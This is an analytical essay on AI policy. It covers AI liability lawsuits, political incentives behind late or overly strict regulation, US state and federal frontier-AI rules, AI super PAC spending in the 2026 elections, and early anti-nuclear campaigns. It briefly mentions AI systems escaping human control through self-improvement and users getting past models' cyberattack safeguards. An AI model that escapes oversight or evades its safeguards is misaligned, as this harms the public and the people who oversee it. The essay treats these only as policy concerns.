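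Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide have tested whether developers are responsible for what their models say. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product, whose maker can be strictly liable for defects. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question. The parents of a 16-year-old brought a similar case against OpenAI in August 2025. These families have chat logs that record what the system did, which victims of a diffuse harm would not have.

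US lawmakers have proposed both more and less liability. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers over defective AI products. The RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make when using their tools, if the developers publish enough information about how the tools work. A 2025 Rhode Island bill is closer to Weil's approach because it would impose strict liability for some injuries to people who were not using the AI system.

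The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove that an AI system had caused their injury. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Arenos Karsten (2025), in *Closing the gap*, criticizes the EU's remaining AI rules for concentrating on preventing harm and offering victims little or no compensation. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025) argues for a special strict-liability rule. A separate directive on defective products, which expressly covers software, applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. It lets individuals claim for injuries, damaged property and lost data without proving negligence, but they still have to show that the product was defective.

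### Harms that courts handle badly

Weil expects many AI harms to be easier to trace than those from greenhouse gases, because a particular company trained the system that did the damage. This is plausible when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, but much less so when thousands of systems and their users each contribute a little to the erosion of shared information.

Courts have occasionally found ways around such problems. In 1980, the Supreme Court of California ruled on a case brought by women who had been harmed by a drug their mothers took during pregnancy, but who could not identify which company had made it. The court allowed them to collect from the drug's makers in proportion to market share. That was reasonable because the makers had all sold the same drug, but AI models differ in how dangerous they are, so market share would be a crude measure of responsibility.

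Gradual harms can outlast the legal deadline for suing, and the companies responsible may no longer exist. Even perfect evidence wouldn't make companies liable for mass job loss, because selling a cheaper substitute for someone's work is generally lawful. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil adds that a company releasing a model close to the frontier may push the leading developers to race ahead with less care, but courts could not reasonably make that company pay for the accidents that followed.

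Nobody can sue after human extinction, and courts might not function after a lesser catastrophe. Developers would therefore have to pay before the harm occurred, for example through near-miss damages or compulsory insurance. Regulators could also tax them on the expected harm. In the revised model by Guerreiro and colleagues, such a tax gives developers the right incentives even if they could never pay for the damage itself. But the regulator would need to estimate the expected harm in advance and charge over-optimistic developers more to offset their optimism. Since it can't observe what developers believe, a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be worried.

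## Why do governments act late, and when do they act early?

Compulsory insurance, a tax on expected harm and a law that halts dangerous training all require a government to act before a disaster. Hume trusted government to drain a meadow when a thousand neighbours would each leave the work to the others, but politicians and officials have their own reasons to wait, and sometimes to be too careful.

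### What voters reward

The best-known evidence comes from US spending on natural disasters. Between 1985 and 2004, disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year. The federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation, or roughly $16 on relief for every dollar on preparation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether voters encourage this imbalance.

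They matched federal spending in about 3,000 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, to test whether the president's party did better in counties where the government had spent more over the previous three years. They compared each county with itself over time to remove the effect of lasting differences between counties, and adjusted for each election to remove national swings.

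When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the vote share of the president's party there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. Across the country, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, although each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These damage figures are averages, and an additional dollar would probably prevent less, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

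Disaster relief won votes for the president's party only when it went to individuals, not when it paid for collective purposes such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for AI safety, because preventing a catastrophe doesn't give individual voters money.

But voters may want prevention and not notice when they get it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a survey of 2,932 Americans on whether the government should put prevention or relief first. Prevention was chosen by 69% and relief by 20%, and most Trump voters and most people who distrust government chose prevention too. Its lead hardly shrank after people had read arguments for both sides. Ballot measures to fund prevention also passed as often as other measures. Politicians may not know this. The paper cites research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents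 cared more about relief.

The two findings are compatible. Survey respondents learn about prevention before giving their opinion, whereas voters may never have heard of the new levee. Surveys probably exaggerate support for sensible policies, but the election results are harder to dismiss. Voters might reward prevention more if it were more visible. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for local projects that involved businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in the counties involved than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways.

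A disaster also draws public attention to prevention, but only briefly. Experts had called the flood danger in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" months before Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005. The year after the storm, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in flood-control bonds. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there ranked flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so the real drop was probably smaller, but public attention to flooding clearly declined.

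### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that the politics of a rule depend on whether its costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) reviews the book in which Wilson named the four combinations.

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A few people pay | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
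| Many people pay | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

A safety rule for frontier developers is a case of what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. The burden would fall on a handful of companies, which would have strong reason to fight the rule, while each member of the public would gain too little to organise, as Olson argued. The entrepreneur is a legislator or campaigner who overcomes this by taking up the cause and using a scandal or crisis to rouse the public. Such rules do pass, but irregularly and often after a shock. A law that cancelled state AI rules would be closer to client politics, because a few developers would gain while the burden was spread thinly over everyone else. On Wilson's theory, it should pass more easily.

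DeLong cites the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody knows who will gain or lose from a policy. This is usually true with AI. An office worker can't tell whether a slowdown in AI development would save her job or delay a medicine she will need. Wilson also thought that no single theory could explain regulation, and that officials' ideas matter as well as the interests that pressure them.

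### Short terms, slow laws and foreign rivals

Suppose a safeguard would prevent a disaster that has a 2% chance of happening in any year. The disaster has about a 45% chance of happening within 30 years, but a president with two years left has only a 4% chance of being in office when it happens. The president would face all of the political backlash against the safeguard but be in office for less than a tenth of its benefit.

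The disaster data don't support the simplest form of the argument that short terms make governments act late. Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness projects completed within one presidential term won no more votes than longer ones, and that voters gave little extra weight to spending in the year before an election. Short terms should also matter less when the danger is close. In September, Amodei warned about groups of AI agents and gave a period of 6 to 12 months, well within President Trump's term.

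Waiting is sometimes sensible, because lawmakers who act too early may target the wrong danger. If they wait too long, though, companies and customers may already depend on the product. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, to explain why Anthropic at first supported only laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and accidents. The disclosures would show lawmakers where stricter rules were needed. By June, Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough to justify compulsory testing, and worried that policy was at least a year behind the technology.

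Governments face the same problem as competing companies. If a country's leaders expect a foreign rival to keep developing AI regardless, they may conclude that restraining their own developers would have large downsides and little benefit.

### When regulators are too strict

Once an agency has the power to approve or forbid a product, its incentives can point the other way. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 1% chance of killing 5,000 people before the regulator withdraws it. Approving it now would save 1,000 lives in the first year and cost 50 on average. But if the drug does turn out to be deadly, 5,000 families will know whom to blame. If the regulator asks for another year of trials, 1,000 patients will die of their disease, and hardly any of their relatives will know that the drug could have saved them. A regulator who wants to avoid blame will wait. (These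 numbers are invented.)

DeLong reports that officials at the US Food and Drug Administration feared another drug like thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, more than the deaths of patients whom a drug still awaiting approval might have saved. Wilson believed that agencies write so many rules mainly to protect themselves from scandal, not to gain power. Voters punish visible failures. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast after Katrina, but the president's party still lost heavily in the next two elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the botched rescue more than the money. They also say governments may spend too much on prevention that people can see, such as airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

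How strict a regulator is depends on which catastrophe it fears. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled US air fares, worried more about a major airline going bankrupt than about passengers paying too much. Similarly, an AI regulator that feared losing a race with China would be lenient, while one that feared being blamed for a cyberattack would be strict.

Governments are likely to act too late when a legislature has to create new powers, when the harm is gradual or hard to trace, and when the companies that would pay are better organised than the people who would benefit. Regulators are likely to be too strict when an official can already refuse approval, when an accident would be sudden and easy to trace to that official's decision, and when people harmed by delay can't tell that they were harmed. Job losses and the erosion of shared information therefore seem likely to get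 too little attention, while an agency that licensed AI models might well become too cautious about hacking and biological weapons. Amodei asks for stricter rules on AI and faster approval of new medicines in the same essay, which is consistent if governments are acting too late on AI and regulators are too strict about medicines.

### Refusal and stalemate in Washington

On September 13, 2026, soon after Amodei proposed that the industry slow down, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were raising dangers that "won't happen". The next day, in a phone call to a conference, he called the fears "a hoax" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of regulatory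 capture and said companies didn't need permission to be careful with their own models.

Fear of falling behind China influenced the decision, but so did disbelief in the danger. A president who thinks it is imaginary won't try to prevent it, even if voters would reward him for doing so. Better evidence might change his mind when different incentives would not.

Congress grew more skeptical of the AI industry but took little additional action. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI than before but had no quick way to do it. The most developed proposal was the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House on July 23. Its sponsors had taken it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The FRONTIER Act would require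 the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

The Democrats' victory in November's elections made AI an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. John Hickenlooper of Colorado complained in a letter that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and proposed a special committee on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership, compared the Senate to a glacier beside a rushing stream. His plan includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading developers, liability for the harm they cause, and a ban on AI systems improving themselves in ways that could let them escape human control (Giella, 2026). A spokesperson for Schumer promised "comprehensive legislation" and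 said Schumer had been working on an AI agenda for months so that Democrats could move quickly in January.

Even a determined leader would have trouble passing a federal AI law. Hickenlooper expects the Democrats to hold at most 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each house. A law passed in the next two years will therefore almost certainly need Republican votes, and probably Trump's signature too.

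### Overriding the states and delaying Europe's rules

Congress has also found it hard to stop states from acting. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is also meant to replace differing state rules with national standards. By late November, neither proposal had become law.

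Under Wilson's theory, the 2025 ban should have passed easily because it offered a large benefit to a few companies. It failed partly because the losses were concentrated too. Governors, state legislators and attorneys general, who are as well organised as any industry, would have lost power. The later proposals offer something in return, such as federal audits, so they look more like a bargain between interest groups, though it may still be a poor one for the public. Roll Call reports that one safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

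The European Union passed a comprehensive law early, then began to retreat from parts of it. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, with most of its requirements to be phased in later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices could be delayed until as late as August 2028. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, and it was also under pressure to make Europe more competitive.

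The Commission's proposal left the main duties on frontier developers in place. Since August 2025, the Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Europe may have been more willing to delay the high-risk rules because they would burden thousands of European businesses, while the frontier rules apply mainly to a few American companies. The missing standards were a real problem too.

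### The rules that did take effect

Two states and the federal government took actions in 2025 and 2026 that directly affected frontier developers. Both federal measures came in June 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an executive order that disclaims any licensing requirement and a June 12 Commerce Department directive that used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

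| Measure | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. | In force since January 2026 |
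| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish similar plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new state office will oversee them. | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| June 2026 executive order | Developers may choose to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. | The administration is running the scheme but keeps details secret |
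| Commerce Department directive | Anthropic had to withdraw two models. | Anthropic restored both on July 1 |

The voluntary scheme may not be entirely voluntary. Lawfare notes that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Companies have good reason to agree to such requests when they have just seen the government force a rival's models off the market. The public can't easily judge how the system works because the administration refused in November to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

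### What made the difference

Low cost to industry best explains the state laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and build in a way to shut the models down. It would also have allowed the state to sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

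SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass both laws and a similar one in Illinois. A rule that costs companies little can still be useful, since incident reports give lawmakers evidence for stricter rules and help outsiders notice when a company breaks its own plan.

A visible accident was neither necessary for legislation nor enough to produce it. Both governors signed their laws before the accidents of summer 2026, and those accidents had not led to a federal statute by the end of November. A demonstration of what AI could do seems to have mattered more to the White House. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking, and Trump signed the executive order two months later. It is encouraging that this happened without a catastrophe,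 but hacking is unusually easy to demonstrate safely, and there is no equivalent test for mass job loss or a concentration of power.

Treating AI as a security problem helped the government act quickly, but only against a specific danger. Garekar reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the models over fears that users could get around their safeguards against cyberattacks. Three months later, Trump cited national security as a reason not to slow down at all. Officials who see AI as a weapon have a reason to keep dangerous models away from criminals and foreign governments, but also to build better ones before China does.

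The power to act without Congress probably mattered as much as the security argument. Garekar points out that the government had to use export controls because no federal law specifically covered AI safety. One department could impose those controls within days, without the votes of 60 senators, and it would have taken most of the blame if hackers had exploited a model it had knowingly left on sale. The theory predicts that a department in this position will be too cautious. Whether 19 days was too long depends on how easily users could have defeated the safeguards and how much customers lost while the models were unavailable. Broad discretion also has dangers. Amodei wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but only for four named types of risk and with protection against political favouritism.

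State politicians' incentives probably helped too. They don't have to negotiate with China, and they can make a name for themselves while Washington is deadlocked. Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who sponsored the California and New York laws, both went on to run for Congress, which fits Wilson's idea of a policy entrepreneur. But independence from Washington doesn't by itself explain which laws passed. California was just as independent in 2024, when SB 1047 failed, and it had more to lose than New York because most American frontier developers are based there.

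### Talks with China

An agreement with China could weaken the main argument against stricter federal rules, which is that China would keep developing AI regardless. In September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could stop either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

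Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included that promise. Neither government has yet accepted a limit that the other could check.

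## Does industry money decide AI policy?

AI companies, their executives and their investors supplied most of the roughly $79 million that AI political committees spent on the 2026 congressional elections. The candidates they backed did not reliably win, and by the end of November neither side of the industry had gotten the federal law it wanted. The spending may still have influenced what politicians dared to propose, but that is much harder to measure.

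### How a super PAC makes a threat

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It may not give money to candidates or plan its advertising with them, so it buys its own ads for or against them. It must name its donors, but a donor can be a non-profit that keeps its own donors secret.

The threat to spend can matter more than the spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 legislators would like to sponsor a bill, and a super PAC with $20 million promises to spend $10 million against each of the first two who do. The legislators have a collective action problem. If all 50 signed together, each would have only a 4% chance of becoming a target, but nobody wants to go first, so the bill is never introduced. The super PAC keeps its $20 million and can make the same threat next year, and its influence doesn't appear in spending records.

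Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, made this approach famous in 2024. It attacked candidates who favoured strict rules for the industry and supported friendly ones in both parties. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that crypto super PACs spent about $133 million that year, including $40 million on the Ohio Senate race. Some reports say $200 million, which is closer to what Fairshake raised. Ohio's Democratic senator, Sherrod Brown, lost, and Fairshake claimed credit. In 2025 Congress passed the industry's preferred law on stablecoins, digital coins whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar.

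Fairshake's threat works only while people believe it, and it became less believable in 2026. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but Brown won. A month earlier, a broader crypto bill had fallen far short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, despite years of campaign spending and at least $8 million of lobbying, as White's *Issue 110* (2026) recounts.

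Fairshake still reported a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that the group won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Groups can buy such a record cheaply by spending small sums in many races. In 2026, crypto groups spent about $150,000 in each of 26 seats. If all 26 candidates won, the groups could report a 96% success rate even with the Ohio defeat included, although 94% of the money spent across the 27 races had gone to the losing candidate.

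### Two networks with different aims

Leading the Future, the largest AI network, copied Fairshake's model and shares a strategist with it. Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Each has one super PAC for Democratic candidates, another for Republicans, and a non-profit that can keep its donors secret.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | August 2025 | Later in 2025 |
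| Main aim | Light regulation under one national standard | Stronger safeguards, with states free to act |
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic ($20 million to the non-profit early in 2026); Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Amount it says it raised | More than $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
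| Spent by the end of June 2026 | More than $24 million | $20 million |

The networks disagree less than their rivalry suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that both support some safeguards, such as protecting children online. They mainly dispute whether a federal standard should override state laws, but Public First's leader, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, would accept an override as part of a comprehensive federal law.

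Anthropic made its gift on the condition that Public First's non-profit not spend it on elections. This condition matters less than it seems to, because if the gift paid for public education that the non-profit would have funded anyway, it freed the same amount of other money for campaigning.

Fundraising totals are a poor guide to either network's strength. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but the super PAC reported $50.1 million for that year in its official filings, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The larger figure probably includes pledges and money held by affiliated groups. Totals can also double-count transfers. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future transferred $10 million to each of its two partisan arms, so adding up the three committees' receipts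 counts that $20 million twice. Spending on particular races is a better measure because it counts the money only once, when it leaves the network.

### The race for New York's 12th District

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI developers. Bores was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future supported the final, weaker version of the act, but CNBC reports that the group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger one.

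By February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores in a New York House primary, and Public First's Democratic arm had responded with $450,000 in his support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the week before the vote, Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million and groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). Bores warned that the attacks would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI.

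On June 23, Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," as quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Published totals for the race differ because they count different groups. Most put Leading the Future's spending at about $8 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts $21.3 million from the two networks together, which leaves about $13 million from Public First. Rogelberg's figure of $19 million in support of Bores also includes other groups, one of which belongs to Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) attributes about $15 million to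 Public First alone, which is harder to reconcile with Sledge's count. By any of these figures, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by at least three to two.

Lasher had been expected to win, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him, so the result doesn't show that $8 million of attacks defeated Bores. Leading the Future also gained little on policy, since Lasher had promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. If its aim was to frighten other legislators, Lasher's views matter less than Bores's defeat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. But those politicians could also have learned from Lasher that a candidate can publicly criticize AI companies and win.

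### The general election

After the primaries, the two networks largely avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White's guide reports that almost three-quarters of the money went to competitive contests, but that figure includes crypto groups and primaries. Over the whole cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, of which $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans.

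In the competitive race where the industry spent the most, its candidate lost. Groups linked to Leading the Future supported Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline". Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) puts AI money in the race at nearly $4.1 million, including spending on a primary runoff. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews.

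Public First had mixed results too. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat, but also spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary to support a Republican who lost in November. Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side lost. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Money or the national swing?

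These defeats are weak evidence that the money had no effect, because Democrats did well across the country and won control of Congress. Suppose a Republican would normally win a seat by 4 points, but the national swing cuts her margin by 6 points and advertising adds 1. She loses by 1 point even though the advertising worked. A 30-point win in a safe seat is equally weak evidence about the effect of money. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to compare similar seats with and without the spending.

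Sherrod Brown's last two Senate races in Ohio allow a rough comparison. He lost in 2024, when Trump carried the state by 11 points, and won in 2026, when the country swung towards the Democrats. Crypto groups spent 60% more against him in the race he won. He faced different opponents, but the national mood explains both results better than the spending does.

Experiments support this conclusion. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on voters' choice of candidate in general elections. Persuasion worked better in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. Crypto's results fit this pattern. White reports that about 63% of the industry's money in competitive primaries went to winners, whereas Fairshake lost three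 of its four competitive general-election races. AI groups did less well in the Illinois primaries in March, where they and the crypto industry "spent big and lost often", according to Fortune (2026).

Anger at the industry may have contributed to the Democrats' victory. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives some of the credit to opposition to data centres. But AI carried little weight when people decided how to vote. Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI rose in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. Few voters will punish a legislator for a bad vote on AI, so a legislator may fear a super PAC more than the voters.

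The threat did not deter every legislator, since House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost. But the bill doesn't clearly show that they would defy Leading the Future, because the group also wants national standards. Nor can anyone count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce because of the threat.

### What lobbying buys

Companies spend much less on lobbying officials directly. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta, which has many interests besides AI, reported about $24 million. Leading the Future spent more than four times OpenAI's 2024 lobbying total just to oppose Bores.

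Research on lobbying gives less support than many people expect to the idea that money decides policy. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington for up to four years and found that the resources of the two sides explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Policy didn't change on most of the issues, because defending existing policy is much easier than changing it.

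Lobbying can still be a good investment. Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) found that lobbying spending had a very small effect on a policy's chance of becoming law but earned companies an average return of over 130%. A small effect can be worth a lot when the stakes are high. If a rule would cost a company $2 billion, lobbying that lowers its chance of passing by half a percentage point is worth $10 million.

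Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, compared policy outcomes on 1,779 questions with the preferences of different groups. They found that wealthy people and business groups had substantial influence, while average citizens had little or none. Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions, so the method relies on the minority of cases in which they differ.

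The advantage existing policy has over proposed changes helps explain why industry money seems more effective at blocking AI laws than at passing them. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI safety law, which suits companies that want light regulation. But it has also failed several times to override state AI laws, the change many of these companies want most.

### Two charges of regulatory capture

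Critics make two nearly opposite accusations of regulatory capture. One is that the industry blocks rules the public needs. The other is that leading companies want rules because these would burden smaller rivals.

The RAISE Act is the best evidence that the industry weakens rules, because Leading the Future supported it only after Governor Hochul had softened it. The network says it wants Congress to regulate AI nationally so that companies don't face 50 different regimes. That is a reasonable aim, and Hochul's changes did bring the law closer to California's, but a company that only wanted consistency would accept a strict national standard as readily as a weak one. In Washington, Trump's hostility to a slowdown and the Senate's 60-vote rule might have blocked a strict law even if nobody had spent any money.

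Regulation could hurt smaller rivals more because compliance would take a larger share of their revenue. If audits and reports cost every developer $5 million a year, a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend half of it, while Anthropic, at its third-quarter pace, would spend less than 0.01 per cent. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, especially rules that keep newcomers out. Citation Needed's *Networks* mentions critics who suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its business.

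The laws passed so far don't fit well with the charge that Anthropic supports regulation to hold back smaller competitors. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic but not start-ups. It is more plausible that regulation gives Anthropic an advantage over large rivals. Anthropic published safety plans before the law required them, so the requirement costs it less than it costs a large rival that had not. Compulsory licences could also shut out newcomers if legislators set the threshold too low. But a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, so Anthropic's motives don't settle whether its proposals are good. It is more useful to ask whom a rule binds, what it costs them and how much harm it prevents.

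The split in the industry weakens Olson's prediction that a few companies with a lot at stake will face an unorganised public. People who want stricter rules now have a rich ally in Public First, but they can't count on its support for rules its donors oppose.

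## What did the campaigns against nuclear technology and GM crops achieve?

Campaigners have several times opposed technologies that governments or large companies were determined to build. In Europe, they kept genetically modified (GM) crops out of almost every field. Protests helped stop nuclear power in some countries but barely slowed it in others. The American campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race did not achieve a freeze, but it probably led to earlier arms talks.

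### The nuclear freeze

American leaders presented the weapons they planned around 1980 as a way to keep the country safe through strength. Presidents Carter and Reagan both backed the MX, a missile whose ten warheads could each strike a different target, and Reagan believed the Soviet Union would negotiate seriously only with a well-armed rival. Reagan also introduced the largest peacetime defence budget in American history. Maar recounts in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that members of his administration talked openly of fighting and winning a limited nuclear war.

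Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, proposed an alternative simple enough to put on a ballot. The United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and could then negotiate cuts. Peace groups had been asking for an American moratorium. Forsberg told them in 1979 that most Americans would agree with them if the Soviet Union had to stop too. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how hard the organisers worked to look respectable. They put their headquarters in St. Louis, far from the East Coast peace groups, and planned to win over churches, unions and professional bodies before getting involved in elections.

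Local supporters of the freeze moved faster than the plan called for. In November 1980 they put the question on the ballot in western Massachusetts, and 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it approved it. According to Maar, it passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Reagan carried on the same day. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. On June 12, nearly a million people marched in New York by Wittner's estimate, though other estimates are closer to 750,000.

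That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, and it passed in all but Arizona. About a third of the American electorate could vote on it. About 10.7 million of the 18 million people who voted, or 60%, were in favour, according to Nukewatch's *New York City, 1982*. The vote in California was much closer, at 52% to 48%, even though the campaign there spent about $2 million on advertising.

These votes were not binding. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution that left the American and Soviet governments to decide when and how to freeze their arsenals. A week later Congress approved money for the MX missile. The Senate rejected the resolution in November, Reagan won re-election by a landslide the next year, and no president ever negotiated a freeze.

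Maar blames politicians who adopted the movement's slogan without committing to its goal, and Reagan's skill at changing the subject. In March 1983 Reagan proposed a shield against incoming missiles, soon nicknamed Star Wars, which offered frightened voters another way to feel safe. Memos in Reagan's presidential library show that his aides had been looking for such an alternative. According to one memo, the White House could not win over any significant part of the movement unless it used "freeze language" itself.

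### Did the Freeze bring about arms control?

In April 1982, within weeks of the first freeze resolution in Congress, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Talks on long-range weapons opened in June. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of ground-based missiles. Historians disagree about how much of this the campaign caused.

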